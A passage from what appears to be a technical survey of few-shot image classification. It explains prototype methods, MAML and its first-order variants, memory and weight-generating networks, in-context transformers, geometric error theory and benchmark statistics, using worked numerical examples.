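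Suppose the text scores favour species B over species A, 0.27 to 0.25, but the query is closer to A's photograph, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 against 0.7 for B's. With β at 5, the two votes are 0.61 for A and 0.22 for B. If α is 1, A wins easily. If α is 0.05, B stays just ahead, at 0.281 to 0.280. The same photograph can decide the answer or hardly affect it, depending on the value chosen for α. A user with one labelled photograph per class has no spare ones on which to test that choice.

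A second version, Tip-Adapter-F, starts with the stored embeddings and adjusts them by training on the support set. On ImageNet, CLIP scored 60.3% using class names alone. Tip-Adapter-F reached 61.3% with one photograph per class and 65.5% with sixteen. Most of the one-shot accuracy therefore came from pretraining, and the labelled photographs added one percentage point.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, keep the stored vote but change the features used for comparison. They argue that each number in a CLIP embedding mixes several factors, such as what an object is and the style of the picture, so a method that sees only a few examples has to separate these factors and also learn which ones matter. They separate the factors beforehand with independent component analysis, a statistical technique, so that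 the examples are needed only to learn which factors matter.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model can compare images only by the information its embedding retains. Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, describe a failure they call supervision collapse, in which a network loses any information it didn't need for its training task. Training can therefore unintentionally produce the learner restricted to breast and bill. If those two features are enough to tell the 100 base species apart, the network doesn't need to represent feet, and two novel species that differ only in their feet can have nearly identical embeddings.

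Vinyals and colleagues ran an experiment that shows the likely size of the effect. They removed 118 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, trained an ordinary classifier on the rest and used its features for 5-way one-shot tests on the missing classes. Accuracy was 87.6%, but it was only 59.8% when they instead removed all 118 dog classes and tested on dogs. Some of the drop occurs because dogs look more alike than random objects do. But the network was also never trained to tell breeds apart, so its features are less likely to capture the details that distinguish them.

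*LAVA* (2022) distinguishes the loss of class information from the loss of information about an image's style. In the second case, the nearest neighbours of a piece of clip art can be photographs from a similar training class instead of other clip art. Doersch and colleagues propose two remedies. One is self-supervised training, which learns from images without class labels and so is less likely to discard information that the labels don't capture. The other is to compare corresponding parts of two images, such as head with head, instead of a single summary of each image. In *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025) study networks that users cannot modify. They show that a frozen network's embeddings of aircraft did not cluster well by type, which makes class averages unreliable. They train a small module on the support set to build a different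 prototype for each query, using information from several layers of the frozen network.

The method also fails on queries that belong to none of the known classes. If the query in the worked example moves from (1, 1) to (1, 1000), the squared distances become 1,000,001 and 1,000,009. Their difference is still 8, so P(A) is still 0.9997, even though the input is nothing like either species. At (−100, 0), P(A) is even closer to 1. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) explains that softmax measures only how likely one known class is relative to the others. A probability of 99.97% therefore means that A is a much better match than B, though both may be poor matches.

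The original distances do contain the missing information, since a distance of 2 is very different from a distance of a million. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposes using the highest raw score, before softmax turns the scores into shares, to judge whether an input is unknown. Siamese and relation networks have a similar advantage in principle, because they score each pair separately and train on many mismatched pairs. A squirrel could therefore get a low score against all five birds.

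But any such test needs a cut-off, which is hard to set from one photograph, and it relies on the embedding to place unknown inputs far from the known classes. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) points out that methods based on distance to a prototype cannot reliably separate unknown inputs that fall in or near a dense region of a known class. If a sixth species differs from A only in its feet, and the network has learned to ignore feet, the new bird's embedding will be right next to A's prototype, and no cut-off will reject it without also rejecting real members of A.

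## Training a model to adapt quickly

Methods that compare embeddings usually leave the network unchanged when a new task arrives. If the network has learned to ignore birds' feet, one photograph of a new species won't make it start using them. Other methods adapt the model to the support set, and learn from earlier tasks how to do so with very few examples.

### Learning where to start

A neural network normally learns by gradient descent. The program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This takes many steps and many examples when the weights start out random. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for starting weights from which one or a few steps would be enough. Their method, MAML, alternates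 between an inner step and an outer step.

The inner step adapts the starting weights θ to one task, using its support set:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; support set)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size. The outer step tries the adapted weights θ′ on the task's queries and then corrects the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θ′; queries)

The sum runs over a batch of tasks, and β is another step size. The program measures the loss at θ′ but adjusts θ, so it doesn't matter how well the starting weights perform before adaptation. In the bird example, each training episode adapts the network to five base species and scores it on other photographs of the same species. For the five new species, the program runs only the inner step.

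Finn and colleagues first tried this on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network was given only a few points on it. An ordinary network trained on all the waves together adapted badly, because the same input had a different correct output in each task. After MAML training, a network could predict the whole wave even when all the points lay in one half of the range. It had learned that the curves were periodic, and used the points to identify the wave.

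On miniImageNet, MAML scored 48.7% in 5-way 1-shot tests. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 28.9%, and picking the nearest embedding scored 41.1%.

### One step on a straight line

A model with a single weight, y = wx, illustrates the effect of a gradient step. The true slope is 2 and the weight starts at 1. The support set is one point on the true line, the loss is the squared error (wx − 2x)², and the step size is 0.5. The gradient is 2x²(w − 2).

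With a support point at x = 1, the gradient is −2, and the step moves w from 1 to 2, the true slope. With a support point at x = 2, the gradient is −8, and the step moves w from 1 to 5, three times as far from the true slope as it started, even though both points are perfectly accurate. Another step on the same point would move w to −7.

In general, each step multiplies the error in the slope by 1 − 2αx². Finn and colleagues let training set the step size as well as the starting weights. If every training task had its support point at x = 1, training would set the step size to 0.5, which gives the right slope after one example for any slope. The training results would be perfect, but they would not show that a point at x = 2 makes the model worse. For points at x = 2, the right step size is 0.125. If half the tasks had points at each position, the step size with the smallest average squared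 error in the slope would be about 0.15, which removes only about 30% of the error at x = 1 and overshoots slightly at x = 2. A learned step size therefore suits the range of tasks it was trained on, and widening that range can make it less accurate on each kind of task.

The starting weight plays much the same role as the prior average in the constellation model. With a step size of 0.1 and a support point at x = 1, the step moves w from 1 to 1.2, one fifth of the way to the true slope. A prior worth four images would also let one new image move the estimate one fifth of the way from the prior average. If the training tasks differed only in slope, the outer step would move the starting weight to their average slope. A large network has no such simple equivalent, but its starting weights also carry information from earlier tasks into the new one.

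### Second derivatives and how to avoid them

To improve the starting weight, the outer step needs to know how changing it would affect the adapted weight. In the slope example, a small change in w changes w′ by the factor 1 − 2αx². The 2x² in this factor is the second derivative of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as w changes. The outer gradient for one task is therefore

(1 − α × second derivative of the support loss) × gradient of the query loss at w′

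In a network, the second derivative becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. Software can avoid writing out the whole matrix, but it still needs an extra pass through the network.

First-order MAML, or FOMAML, replaces the bracket with 1. Finn and colleagues found that this made computation about 33% faster and lowered one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet only from 48.7% to 48.1%. They suggested that the second derivatives may usually be close to zero, because networks of this type are almost linear over short distances.

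In the slope example, the shortcut fails when the step overshoots. With α = 0.1 and x = 1, the bracket is 0.8, so leaving it out changes only the size of the correction. With α = 0.5 and x = 2, the bracket is −3, so leaving it out also reverses the correction's direction. The step takes the weight past 2, to 5, so FOMAML lowers the starting weight when it should raise it towards 2. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that the shortcut introduces an irreducible bias into the outer gradient.

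Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed a still simpler method called Reptile. It takes several gradient steps on one task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result:

θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ)

Here ε sets how far they move. Reptile doesn't need to divide a task into support and query examples. With only one inner step, it is the same as ordinary training on all the tasks together, which gives a flat line at zero for the sine waves, but with several steps it behaves differently. Nichol and colleagues used an approximation for small steps to show that MAML, FOMAML and Reptile all have the effect of lowering the average loss over all tasks. They also have a second effect, which is to bring the gradients from different examples of the same task into closer agreement, so that a step that helps with some examples also helps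 with the rest. With two gradients per task, the weight of the second effect relative to the first is 2α for MAML, α for FOMAML and α/2 for Reptile.

Reptile scored 50.0% on miniImageNet, slightly above MAML, but both methods processed all the queries in an episode together, which let information pass between queries through the network's normalisation layers. When Reptile handled each query separately, it scored 47.1%, which is the fairer guide for someone who photographs one bird at a time. The shortcuts also lost more accuracy on a harder test with 20 handwritten characters, where FOMAML and Reptile scored about 89% and MAML scored 95.8%.

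### Storing the example in a memory

In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) kept the network's weights fixed after training and stored new examples in an external memory, a table of numbers that the network can write to and read from.

In each training episode, the network receives a sequence of images of handwritten characters. Each image arrives with the correct label of the previous image, and the network must predict the new image's label. It has to hold each image in memory until the label arrives, store the two together and retrieve them when a similar image appears. The program shuffles the labels between episodes, so the network can't succeed by learning fixed labels in its weights. A character labelled 3 in one episode may be labelled 5 in the next.

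The model reads its memory by averaging the rows, weighting each by its similarity to the new image, as in a matching network. It writes new information to either the least used row or the most recently used one.

Santoro and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 episodes of five characters each, then tested it on new characters. The second time a character appeared, after one labelled example, the network identified it correctly 82.8% of the time. By the fifth time, accuracy was 94.9%. On the first appearance, accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 20% for random guessing, because the network had learned to avoid labels that already belonged to other characters.

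People scored 57.3% on a character's second appearance. They couldn't look back or take notes, so the test measured their memory for arbitrary labels as well as their ability to recognise characters. The program erased the network's memory between episodes, which helped the network learn. Without this, training on five-character episodes was much slower, although a version with ten characters reached similar accuracy. In practice, someone would have to decide when one task ended and the next began to erase the memory at the right time.

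### Writing the weights directly

*Learning feed-forward one-shot learners* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2016) describes a network, called a learnet, that takes a single example of a class and outputs weights for a second network that recognises other members of that class. During training, the program tests the second network on another image and uses its errors to improve the learnet. After training, adapting to a new class takes no gradient steps.

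The difficulty is the number of weights to produce. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. If the learnet describes the example by 100 numbers and has a separate connection from each number to each weight, it needs a million parameters for this one small layer. Bertinetto and colleagues instead write the layer as

y = M′ diag(w(z)) M x + b(z)

Here x is the layer's input, z is the example, and M and M′ are matrices that stay the same for every task. The learnet produces only an offset b(z) and the 100 numbers in w(z), which strengthen or weaken 100 fixed combinations of the inputs. This reduces the total from a million parameters to 30,000, not counting the offset.

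In tests with 20 characters from unfamiliar alphabets, the best learnet had an error rate of 28.6%, compared with 33.6% for the best Siamese network of similar design. Both networks were deliberately small, and the learnet produced the weights of only one middle layer and the final comparison.

Requeima, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes*, applied the idea to a larger network. Their system, CNAPs, starts with an image network trained on ImageNet and keeps its original weights fixed. Other networks take the support set as input and produce two numbers for each of the image network's feature maps (grids that record where a feature appears), one to scale the map and one to shift it. These numbers make up less than 0.7% of the model's parameters. CNAPs also produces the weights of the final classifier, so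 it can adapt to a new task in a single pass. It was at least five times faster than learning the same scales and shifts by gradient descent, and more accurate when there were few examples.

### How much does the inner step change?

MAML's inner step might reorganise the whole network for the new task, or the network might already have suitable features and need to change only its last layer. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) calls the first rapid learning and the second feature reuse.

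They studied a network with four convolutional layers, called the body, followed by a final layer, called the head, which turns features into class scores. The head has to change because the same output may stand for dogs in one task and airplanes in the next. To find out whether the body also had to change, they trained networks with MAML as usual and then froze some or all of the body while adapting to new tasks.

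They also tried two simpler methods. ANIL adapts only the head during both training and testing. NIL takes a network trained by ANIL, removes its head and labels queries by a similarity-weighted vote, as a matching network does. The table gives their 5-way accuracy on miniImageNet.

| What adapts to the new task | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
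| Head only, after MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Head only, in training and testing (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No weights; a vote by similarity (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Freezing the entire body lowered one-shot accuracy by only 0.6 points. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's output before and after the inner step, on a scale where 1 means identical. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. The researchers concluded that MAML's performance comes mostly from reusing features it has already learned. On this benchmark, then, a MAML network uses the labelled photographs mainly to learn which output belongs to which class, and a fixed embedding with a simple vote is equally accurate.

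The inner step still seemed useful during training. With the same vote, one-shot accuracy was 48.4% using features from MAML training, 39.7% using features from an ordinary classifier, and 32.9% using features from an untrained network. But SimpleShot's adjustments greatly improved an ordinary classifier's features for this kind of comparison. Some of MAML's advantage may therefore come from features that suit the vote without adjustment, rather than from features that contain more information.

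### When the features have to change

Raghu and colleagues acknowledged that they had mainly studied miniImageNet and handwritten characters, where features learned from the base classes are likely to suit the new classes.

*BOIL* (Oh et al., 2020) reverses ANIL's simplification by freezing the head in the inner step and changing only the body. Since the head is fixed, the body has to change its features until each support photograph produces the right output. With one example per class, BOIL scored 56.8% on cars, compared with 45.3% for MAML and 46.8% for ANIL. On miniImageNet, it was only about two points ahead of either.

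BOIL also did better when the new task came from a different collection, though all the methods did poorly. Trained on birds and tested on cars, BOIL scored 35.4%, MAML 32.2% and ANIL 33.1%, where guessing gives 20%. Oh and colleagues say their settings favoured BOIL, but that it also did best when they tuned each method separately. Changing the features seems to help in an unfamiliar domain, but it makes up only a small part of the shortfall.

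Requeima and colleagues tested CNAPs on many image collections, with varying numbers of examples. When they turned off the scaling and shifting of features, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 55.5% on handwritten characters and from 92.1% to 75.9% on handwritten digits. The features probably needed adjusting for handwriting because the fixed network had learned them from photographs.

CNAPs had not been trained on the digits, but it had been trained on other handwritten characters, which probably helped it learn what adjustments to make. The same adjustments added only about two points on traffic signs, which were also absent from training. As in the slope example, how well the model adapts may depend on whether it has been trained on similar tasks.

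One example may also leave it unclear which features to change. In *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination*, Zeng (2025) imagines a system trained to name fruit, which has learned to place red and green apples close together. That embedding is wrong for a new task of sorting fruit by colour. But if the support set contains one red apple and one green pear, the labels fit sorting by either type or colour, and no adaptation method can determine from them which one the user wants. Zeng's method represents each class as a mixture of learned components and uses gradient steps to adjust the mixture for a new task. On miniImageNet with one example per class, those steps raised accuracy by 0.04 points for a small network and 1.06 points for a larger one.

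### Transformers trained on many small tasks

Recent work combines several of these ideas in a transformer, a network that processes a set or sequence of items and can use information from the others when processing each one. The transformer takes the support examples and the query together and predicts the query's label. Its weights stay fixed, so it adapts in one forward pass, as Santoro and colleagues' network did, but without a separate memory.

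A transformer can learn a procedure for the slope problem this way. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which transformers trained on many linear functions could estimate new ones from examples in their input.

In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025), Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues trained a system called GEOM on 5-way 5-shot tasks from 30 small image datasets covering ten domains, including plants, vehicles and microscope images. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, and the system attaches a code for its label. The transformer then predicts the query's label from the whole set of examples, regardless of their order.

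To test GEOM on unfamiliar material, Braccaioli and colleagues left an entire domain out of its training. They found that training on many small datasets sometimes matched or beat training on one large dataset. The test is not fully strict, because the network that produces the embeddings had already been trained on ImageNet. When the large-animal domain is left out, for example, the transformer isn't trained on it, but the embedding network has already been trained on ImageNet's many animal images.

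*RepICL* (2026) trains one transformer to work with embeddings from several image networks. It starts from CAML, an earlier transformer trained on small tasks. Like Santoro and colleagues, it shuffles the labels in every episode so that the transformer has to use the examples. Researchers have trained language models in much the same way. According to *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models trained on a wide range of few-shot tasks do better on unseen ones, and one group replaced meaningful labels with random ones to make the model rely on the examples.

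These transformers can also keep using a strategy from training when it no longer suits the conditions. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained small transformers on regression tasks whose input could include a description of the likely answer as well as examples. When the descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, the transformers came close to the best possible predictions. When the reliability changed and there were no examples, they still gave the descriptions about the same weight as in training. For instance, a transformer trained on descriptions that are right 90% of the time gives them roughly 90% weight even if they are now always right. The reverse change, from perfect descriptions in training to 90% reliable ones in testing, did little harm.

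*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) studies a similar setting mathematically. It assumes that all tasks come from a single probability distribution, and the goal is to bound the average error over that distribution. Such a bound would not cover a task from a different distribution, and the user of a one-shot system may have no way of knowing whether their task is covered.

### Does explicit meta-learning still pay?

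A fair test of meta-learning has to separate its benefit from that of simply seeing more data. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) does this for models that predict how neural activity responds to stimulation. Recording sessions differ, so the model has to adjust to each one from a small set of measurements. Ordinary training on many earlier sessions worked much better than training on one session alone. Meta-learning with MAML, using the same network and data, worked better still at every number of measurements tested.

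Meta-learning may also help language models. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that adding it to the pretraining of models with 11 million to 570 million parameters made them better at finding names in text. These models are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the largest ones would benefit.

The case for MAML is weaker for ordinary photographs. In 2018, Nichol and colleagues expected plain joint training followed by fine-tuning to remain a strong competitor, partly because ordinary gradient descent already produces some of MAML's second effect. In results that Requeima and colleagues reproduce, first-order MAML scored below plain fine-tuning on all ten image collections. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) notes that MAML-based methods do worse when training and test tasks come from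 different datasets.

Explicit meta-learning therefore still seems worthwhile for someone who has many earlier tasks of the same kind, such as recording sessions, and expects the next one to resemble them. It is harder to justify for the five birds, because a frozen pretrained network that compares class averages can already label birds accurately from one photograph per species. Meta-learning would also require labelled photographs of many other species.

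## When a single example is enough

The nearest-prototype rule assigns an image to the class with the closest average. Whether it works for a given pair of classes depends on how the network arranges their images. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) derived a formula for this relationship in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*.

Researchers gave ResNet50, an image network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, photographs from 1,000 classes it had never seen. They then tested a rule for telling two classes apart on every pair of new classes. The rule was right 92.0% of the time with one example of each class and 98.6% with five. With raw pixels or an untrained network, accuracy was only about 50 to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

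These are two-way tests, so the scores are higher than five-way scores would be. If a photograph of a bird had an 8% chance of being closer to any given wrong class than to its own, then with four wrong classes the total error could be as high as 32%.

### A signal-to-noise ratio for two classes

The embeddings of all the images in a class form a cloud. Sorscher and colleagues treat each cloud as an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. For queries from class 1 that the rule might assign to class 2, they predict

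error = H(SNR)

Here SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio and H(x) is the area under the standard bell curve beyond x. A ratio of 0 gives 50% error, which is guessing. A ratio of 1 gives about 16%, and a ratio of 2 about 2.3%. The main terms of the ratio are

SNR = ½ × [S + (R₂²/R₁² − 1)/m] ÷ √(1/(Dm) + O₂/m + O₁)

- m is the number of support examples per class.
- R₁ and R₂ are the sizes of the clouds. R₁² is the average squared distance of class 1's images from their centre.
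- S is the signal, the squared distance between the two centres divided by R₁². If S is 1, the centres are as far apart as a typical image of class 1 is from its own centre.
- D is the effective number of directions in which class 1 spreads. It equals the squared sum of the variances in all directions, divided by the sum of their squares. Equal spread in ten directions gives 10, and spread almost entirely in one direction gives about 1.
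- O₁ and O₂ measure how far each cloud's spread overlaps with the line joining the centres. If one tenth of class 1's variance lies along that line, O₁ is S/10.

The term with R₂²/R₁² makes errors more common in one class than the other. A support example from a widely spread class tends to lie far from that class's other images, so the rule assigns too many of them to a more compact class. If S is 0.5 and R₂² is half of R₁², the numerator is zero at one shot, and the rule does no better than chance on class 1's images. In one test on two flowers, it was right on 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than chance. Averaging the two figures would hide the difference. The effect shrinks as m grows.

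### Why it helps to vary in many directions

A single support photograph is almost never at the centre of its class, because it has its own pose, lighting and background. The same is true of the query. If a class varies in only one direction, two of its images may lie on the same side of the centre and look alike, or on opposite sides and look very different. The distance between them is then a poor guide to whether they belong to the same class.

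When there are many directions, two random displacements from the centre are almost at right angles. If every image lies at distance R from the centre, the squared distance between two images averages 2R², with a standard deviation of 2R²/√D, where D is the number of directions. The standard deviation is R² for four directions and 0.2R² for a hundred. The less these distances vary, the more reliably the rule detects the extra distance to the wrong class.

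If the clouds are the same size and have no overlap, and S is 1, the one-shot ratio is ½√D. Four directions give a ratio of 1 and sixteen give 2. Sorscher and colleagues measured about 35 directions in the trained network, which would give an error of about 0.15% in this idealised case. The network's embedding has 2,048 numbers, but a random 200 of them worked almost as well as the full set.

In this case only the product of D and m matters, so doubling the number of directions has the same effect as doubling the number of examples. Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* also lists the smaller noise terms that the formula omits. Two of these shrink with the square of m and make little difference with three or more examples, so the formula is probably least accurate at one shot.

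The benefit comes from spreading a fixed amount of variation over more directions. Adding irrelevant variation makes the cloud bigger and lowers S. *When predict can also explain* (2024) applies the formula to representations with added noise and finds that the error rises steadily with the noise. This distinction may also explain why *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) appears to disagree. It suggests that the best embedding for one-shot use has fewer dimensions than the best for ten-shot use, but this hypothesis concerns the embedding as a whole, and removing directions that contain only noise would help under either account.

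### The error that more examples cannot remove

O₁ is the only noise term that does not shrink as m, the number of support examples, grows, because it comes from the query. Suppose two species differ mainly in how dark their plumage is. Shade would shift a photograph of the paler bird towards the darker species' centre. More support photographs would locate the two centres more accurately, but the next query might still be in shade.

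For example, suppose S is 1, D is 16, the clouds are equal in size, and one sixteenth of each cloud's variance lies along the line between the centres. The predicted error is then about 12% with one example, 4.6% with five and 2.3% with an unlimited number. With unlimited examples, the ratio is half the distance between the centres divided by the standard deviation of class 1 along the line joining them.

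A classifier that accounts for the shape of each class's cloud of points can sometimes avoid this error by tilting the boundary. But it must estimate that shape from examples, and one photograph contains no information about how a class's points are spread. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) identifies this estimation as the bottleneck for linear classifiers trained on few labels. Sorscher and colleagues found that a more sophisticated linear classifier did about as well as the prototype rule up to roughly eight examples per class.

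The bell curve is also an assumption, and *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) does not rely on it. If the true centres are known, the worst possible error is 1/(1 + SNR²), so a ratio of 2 guarantees only that the error is at most 20%. A species could reach this limit if one fifth of its photographs showed juveniles and fell exactly halfway between its centre and the rival's, while the rest showed adults and fell slightly on the far side of its own centre. The full theorem allows for error in estimating the centres, but it requires at least ten examples per class, so it gives a one-shot user no guarantee.

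Luthra and colleagues also pretrained several networks on images without labels and measured how variance within classes changed. The variance along the lines between class centres, divided by the squared distance between the centres, fell from roughly 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13. Total variance within classes, divided by the same squared distance, fell much less. Pretraining had therefore removed most of the variation that causes errors, and much less of the rest, without using any labelled examples.

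### How well the formula fits

To test their formula, Sorscher and colleagues estimated its terms from 500 photographs of each new class. The predicted errors closely matched the actual ones, although real clouds are not ellipsoids. The formula also fitted recordings from macaques shown images of 64 synthetic objects. The recordings came from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. With these recordings as embeddings, the rule was 84% accurate with five examples per class.

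Other researchers have used the formula more widely. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) reports accurate predictions for networks that must recognise relational rules they were not trained on. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (2024), St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris measured the same properties in human brain scans. They found that accuracy varied between brain regions mainly because of the distance between class centres, whereas it varied between the layers of most networks mainly because of the number of directions.

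Someone with one photograph per class cannot calculate the formula, because its terms describe whole clouds of examples. They could measure the terms on old classes and assume the new ones are similar. Sorscher and colleagues found similar geometry in the training classes and the new ones, but both sets came from ImageNet.

They also made prototypes without photographs, by converting the names of the new classes into points in the image embedding. This gave 93.4% accuracy on pairs, slightly better than the pretrained system achieved with one labelled photograph of each class. The prototypes made from names were usually further from the true centres, but the line between them ran in a direction in which the clouds varied less. Photographs did better once there were at least two per class.

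### Separation in high dimensions

A second theory addresses the narrower problem of picking out one point from a large set. In *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021), Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues wanted to correct a deployed model after a single error without retraining it. Their basic theorem assumes that all the points lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and that the new point, x, comes from a distribution that is not too concentrated, meaning its density is nowhere more than C/rⁿ times that of a uniform distribution over the ball.

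They count x as separable from another point y if

α(x·x) ≥ x·y

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Geometrically, a flat boundary at right angles to x, placed at a fraction α of its distance from the origin, has y on the other side. The theorem requires α to be more than ½ and at most 1, and r to be between 1/(2α) and 1. If the set contains fewer than

δ(2rα)ⁿ/C

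points, then x is separable from all of them with a probability greater than 1 − δ.

The proof compares volumes. For each y, the positions of x that would fail the test form a ball of radius at most 1/(2α). If α is 0.8, that radius is 0.625, and in 100 dimensions a ball of this size fills only about 4 × 10⁻²¹ of the unit ball. Because the distribution isn't too concentrated, x is very unlikely to fall inside it. Adding up this probability over all the points in the set gives the theorem.

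With α = 0.8, r = 0.9, C = 1 and δ = 0.01, one point in 100 dimensions is separable from almost 70 trillion others with 99% probability. In ten dimensions, the same formula's limit is less than one other point, so it gives no guarantee.

Separating one point is only memorisation. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2021), in *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning*, extend the argument to other members of a new class. With one example x, their rule accepts a query if it reaches at least a distance θ from the origin in the direction of x. They assume that the class lies in a ball of radius v, and the example must be further than v from the origin. Let Δ be the difference between these two distances. If the class fills its ball evenly and the old data fill the unit ball evenly, the theorem gives

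missed members ≤ ½ × [√(v² − (Δ − θ)²) ÷ v]ⁿ

false alarms ≤ ½ × [√(1 − θ²)]ⁿ

Suppose v is 0.3, the example is 0.9 from the origin and θ is 0.5, so Δ is 0.6. In ten dimensions, the rule might miss up to 28% of the new class and wrongly accept up to 12% of the old data. In 100 dimensions, those limits fall to 0.14% and less than one in a million.

These guarantees fail when the data are concentrated in a few dimensions. Gorban and colleagues point out that data along a straight line have one dimension, however many numbers describe each point. The guarantees may therefore be weak for an embedding with 2,048 numbers if its images vary in only a few directions.

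Tight clusters also violate the basic theorem's assumption. In 100 dimensions, a cluster of radius 0.1 fills 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the unit ball. If all the new points fell in it, their density would be at least 10¹⁰⁰ times that of an even spread, but the example above allows a factor of only about 38,000. This is a problem for one-shot learning because metric learning tries to produce tight clusters. Gorban and colleagues therefore proved another version that separates whole clusters if their centres are well spread. For clusters of radius 0.1, it covers about 93,000 other clusters in 100 dimensions but only 30 in 50 dimensions.

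### Where real networks depart from the theory

In both Sorscher and colleagues' formula and the separation theorems, the error falls exponentially as directions are added. H(x) shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so with equal clouds and no overlap, the error predicted by the formula falls roughly as e^(−S²Dm/8). The formula estimates the error for clouds that someone has measured, while the theorems give a guarantee for any distribution that meets their conditions. Tyukin and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how often real embeddings meet those conditions.

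The theories differ most in how they treat overlap. The formula has a separate term for spread along the line between two classes, but the theorems only limit how concentrated the data can be. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) shows how much this matters.

Avidan and colleagues used DINOv3, an image network with seven billion parameters, to calculate the centre of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from roughly 1,300 images per class. Assigning each image to the centre whose direction it matched best gave 85.5% accuracy. Because the centres were based on far more images than in a one-shot test, nearly all the remaining errors were ones that more examples could not remove. Accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers rotated each class's cloud of points at random about its own centre, which left the cloud's size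 and the distances between centres unchanged.

The errors therefore came from the directions in which the clouds spread. Each class's cloud spread towards its own centre and the centres of a few rival classes. When Avidan and colleagues kept only the six strongest rivals for each class, accuracy was within 3% of the result with all 1,000 classes. The leopard's rivals included the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah. One of the king crab's rivals was "plate", presumably because they often appear together in photographs. The code is "sparse" because these few directions determine most of the result. The same pattern appeared in language and audio models.

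A class's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. Among 89 classes with almost the same size relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. For someone choosing five bird species, one close lookalike may affect accuracy more than many unrelated species.

Avidan and colleagues also derived a bell-curve formula for many classes. It overestimated accuracy in every model they tried, because extreme images were more common than a bell curve predicts. They corrected this by enlarging all of a model's clouds by the same factor, which was 1.32 for DINOv3. The corrected predictions closely followed the differences between classes. But they fitted the factor to each model's measured accuracy, so a user would need many labelled images to calculate it for a new domain.

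### Outside the training domain

Most of the image tests used ImageNet photographs, but Sorscher and colleagues also ran networks on the grey synthetic objects from the monkey study, which gives some indication of what happens with other images. With five examples per class, the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, fell from 94% on new ImageNet classes to 80% on these objects, and ResNet50's fell from 98.6% to 93%. The synthetic objects may also have been harder to tell apart, so the change in the type of image may not explain the whole drop.

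The formula suggests several ways in which an unfamiliar domain could cause errors. If two species differ only in their feet and the network ignores feet, their centres almost coincide, so S is close to zero and the error is close to 50% with any number of examples. A network trained on photographs might also spread X-rays mainly by exposure, which would increase errors if exposure varied along the line between two diagnoses. Or it might place all X-rays in a small region where they vary in few directions, and the separation theorems offer no useful guarantee there.

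A user could check for the last problem by measuring how many directions the embeddings of unlabelled images occupy. Checking the distance between centres and the overlaps would require several labelled images per class, which a one-shot user does not have.

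## Benchmarks and what their scores measure

A user with one labelled photograph per class has none left for testing, so published benchmark scores are often the only evidence of how well a system will work. The scores are averages over hundreds or thousands of artificial tasks, and small changes to the test can change them a lot.

### From episodes to a score

To produce a score, researchers draw an episode from the novel classes, give the model the support set and record the fraction of queries it labels correctly. They repeat this T times and report the average accuracy with a 95% confidence interval:

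average ± 1.96 × σ/√T

Here σ is the standard deviation of accuracy from one episode to the next. The interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average. Running four times as many episodes halves the interval's width but doesn't change σ.

In the five-bird test, Chen and colleagues reported 60.5% ± 0.8 over 600 episodes for their baseline that compares directions. The ± 0.8 is the uncertainty in the average, and it implies that accuracy varied between episodes with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Some of that variation is luck in which queries came up, since each episode had only 80. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points, which comes from the choice of species and support photographs. If this remaining variation follows a bell curve, about one user in six would have a system that is right less than 52% of the time, and one in forty would have one that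 is right less than 43% of the time.

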